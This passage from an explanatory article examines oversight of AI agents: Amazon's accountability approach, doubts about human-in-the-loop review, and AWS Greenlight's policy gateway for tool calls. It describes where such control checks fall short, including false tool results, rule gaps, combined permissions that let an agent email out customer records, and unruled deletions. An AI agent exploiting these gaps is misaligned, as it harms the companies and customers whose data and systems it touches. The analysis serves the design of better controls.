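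Amazon's alternative, which Brandwine calls "accountability end to end", gives every agent its own identity and records on whose behalf it acted. The person who deployed the agent remains responsible for what it does. Amazon also uses narrow permissions and automated limits. Clear responsibility gives people a reason to set up agents carefully, and the records help them trace a failure, but neither restores deleted data.

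Hembree notes that Amazon has a commercial interest here, since customers can run many more agents if people don't have to approve each action. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* lists Google, Microsoft and IBM as agreeing with Brandwine. Their positions differ more in Hembree's account, where Google still has people overseeing its security agents and IBM wants human accountability at every stage of AI development.

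### AWS Greenlight

On 1 December 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, a service that enforces rules on what agents may do. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that it is available as a preview. In its Chinese-language press release, *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, AWS promises that agents will always stay within set boundaries, so that companies can let them run autonomously.

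AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, explained the need for it by saying that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has a success rate of about 35% over 1,000 loops (quoted in Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). The calculation, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, gives about 37%. Like the earlier calculation about unchecked assumptions, it assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one.

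The calculation also supports checking an agent's work more than it supports using Greenlight. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service that blocks tool calls that violate a company's policies. An agent could book a flight for the wrong day without violating any policy.

CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, explains how the service works. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, its data and the agent's past behaviour. Software then uses mathematical logic to search every possible order of tool calls for one that would break a rule. Once the company's staff approve the rules, a gateway checks each tool call against them. The agent can't see or change the rules, and it can't use unapproved tools or network addresses.

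Because the rules can take account of earlier actions, they can catch violations that a check of single calls would miss. Suppose a shop lets its agent refund up to $100 per order. Five $90 refunds for the same order would each pass a limit on single payments, but a rule that adds them up would stop the second. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that Greenlight also looks for gaps and conflicts in the rules, and for combinations of access that could allow an unintended action. For example, permission to read customer records and permission to send email may each be reasonable, but together they let an agent send those records to anyone.

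This design would have suited Yue's case, because a rule kept outside the conversation can't be lost from it. It also covers cases that nobody thought to test. But it doesn't replace a sandbox, since a permitted database script can still be wrong. According to CBINEWS, companies can use Greenlight with an open-source agent sandbox.

AWS's documentation lists many of the mathematical proof's limits. Frank Dickson, an analyst at Dickson Research, told CBINEWS that the analysis assumes each tool did what it reported doing. The proof does not cover errors such as an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". AWS's own research found the same weakness in harnesses that return false results. A rule written for one spelling of a value may also miss another spelling.

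Dickson adds that mathematics can show that a set of rules is consistent but not that they are the right rules. Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst at Infotech, says that a person has to interpret instructions such as using good judgement with upset customers. He also wants to know what Greenlight does when an agent attempts something that no rule covers. In the shop example, the agent needs the database tool to do its job, so the owner would have to approve that tool. If no rule mentions inactive customer accounts, the agent could delete them all without breaking a rule.
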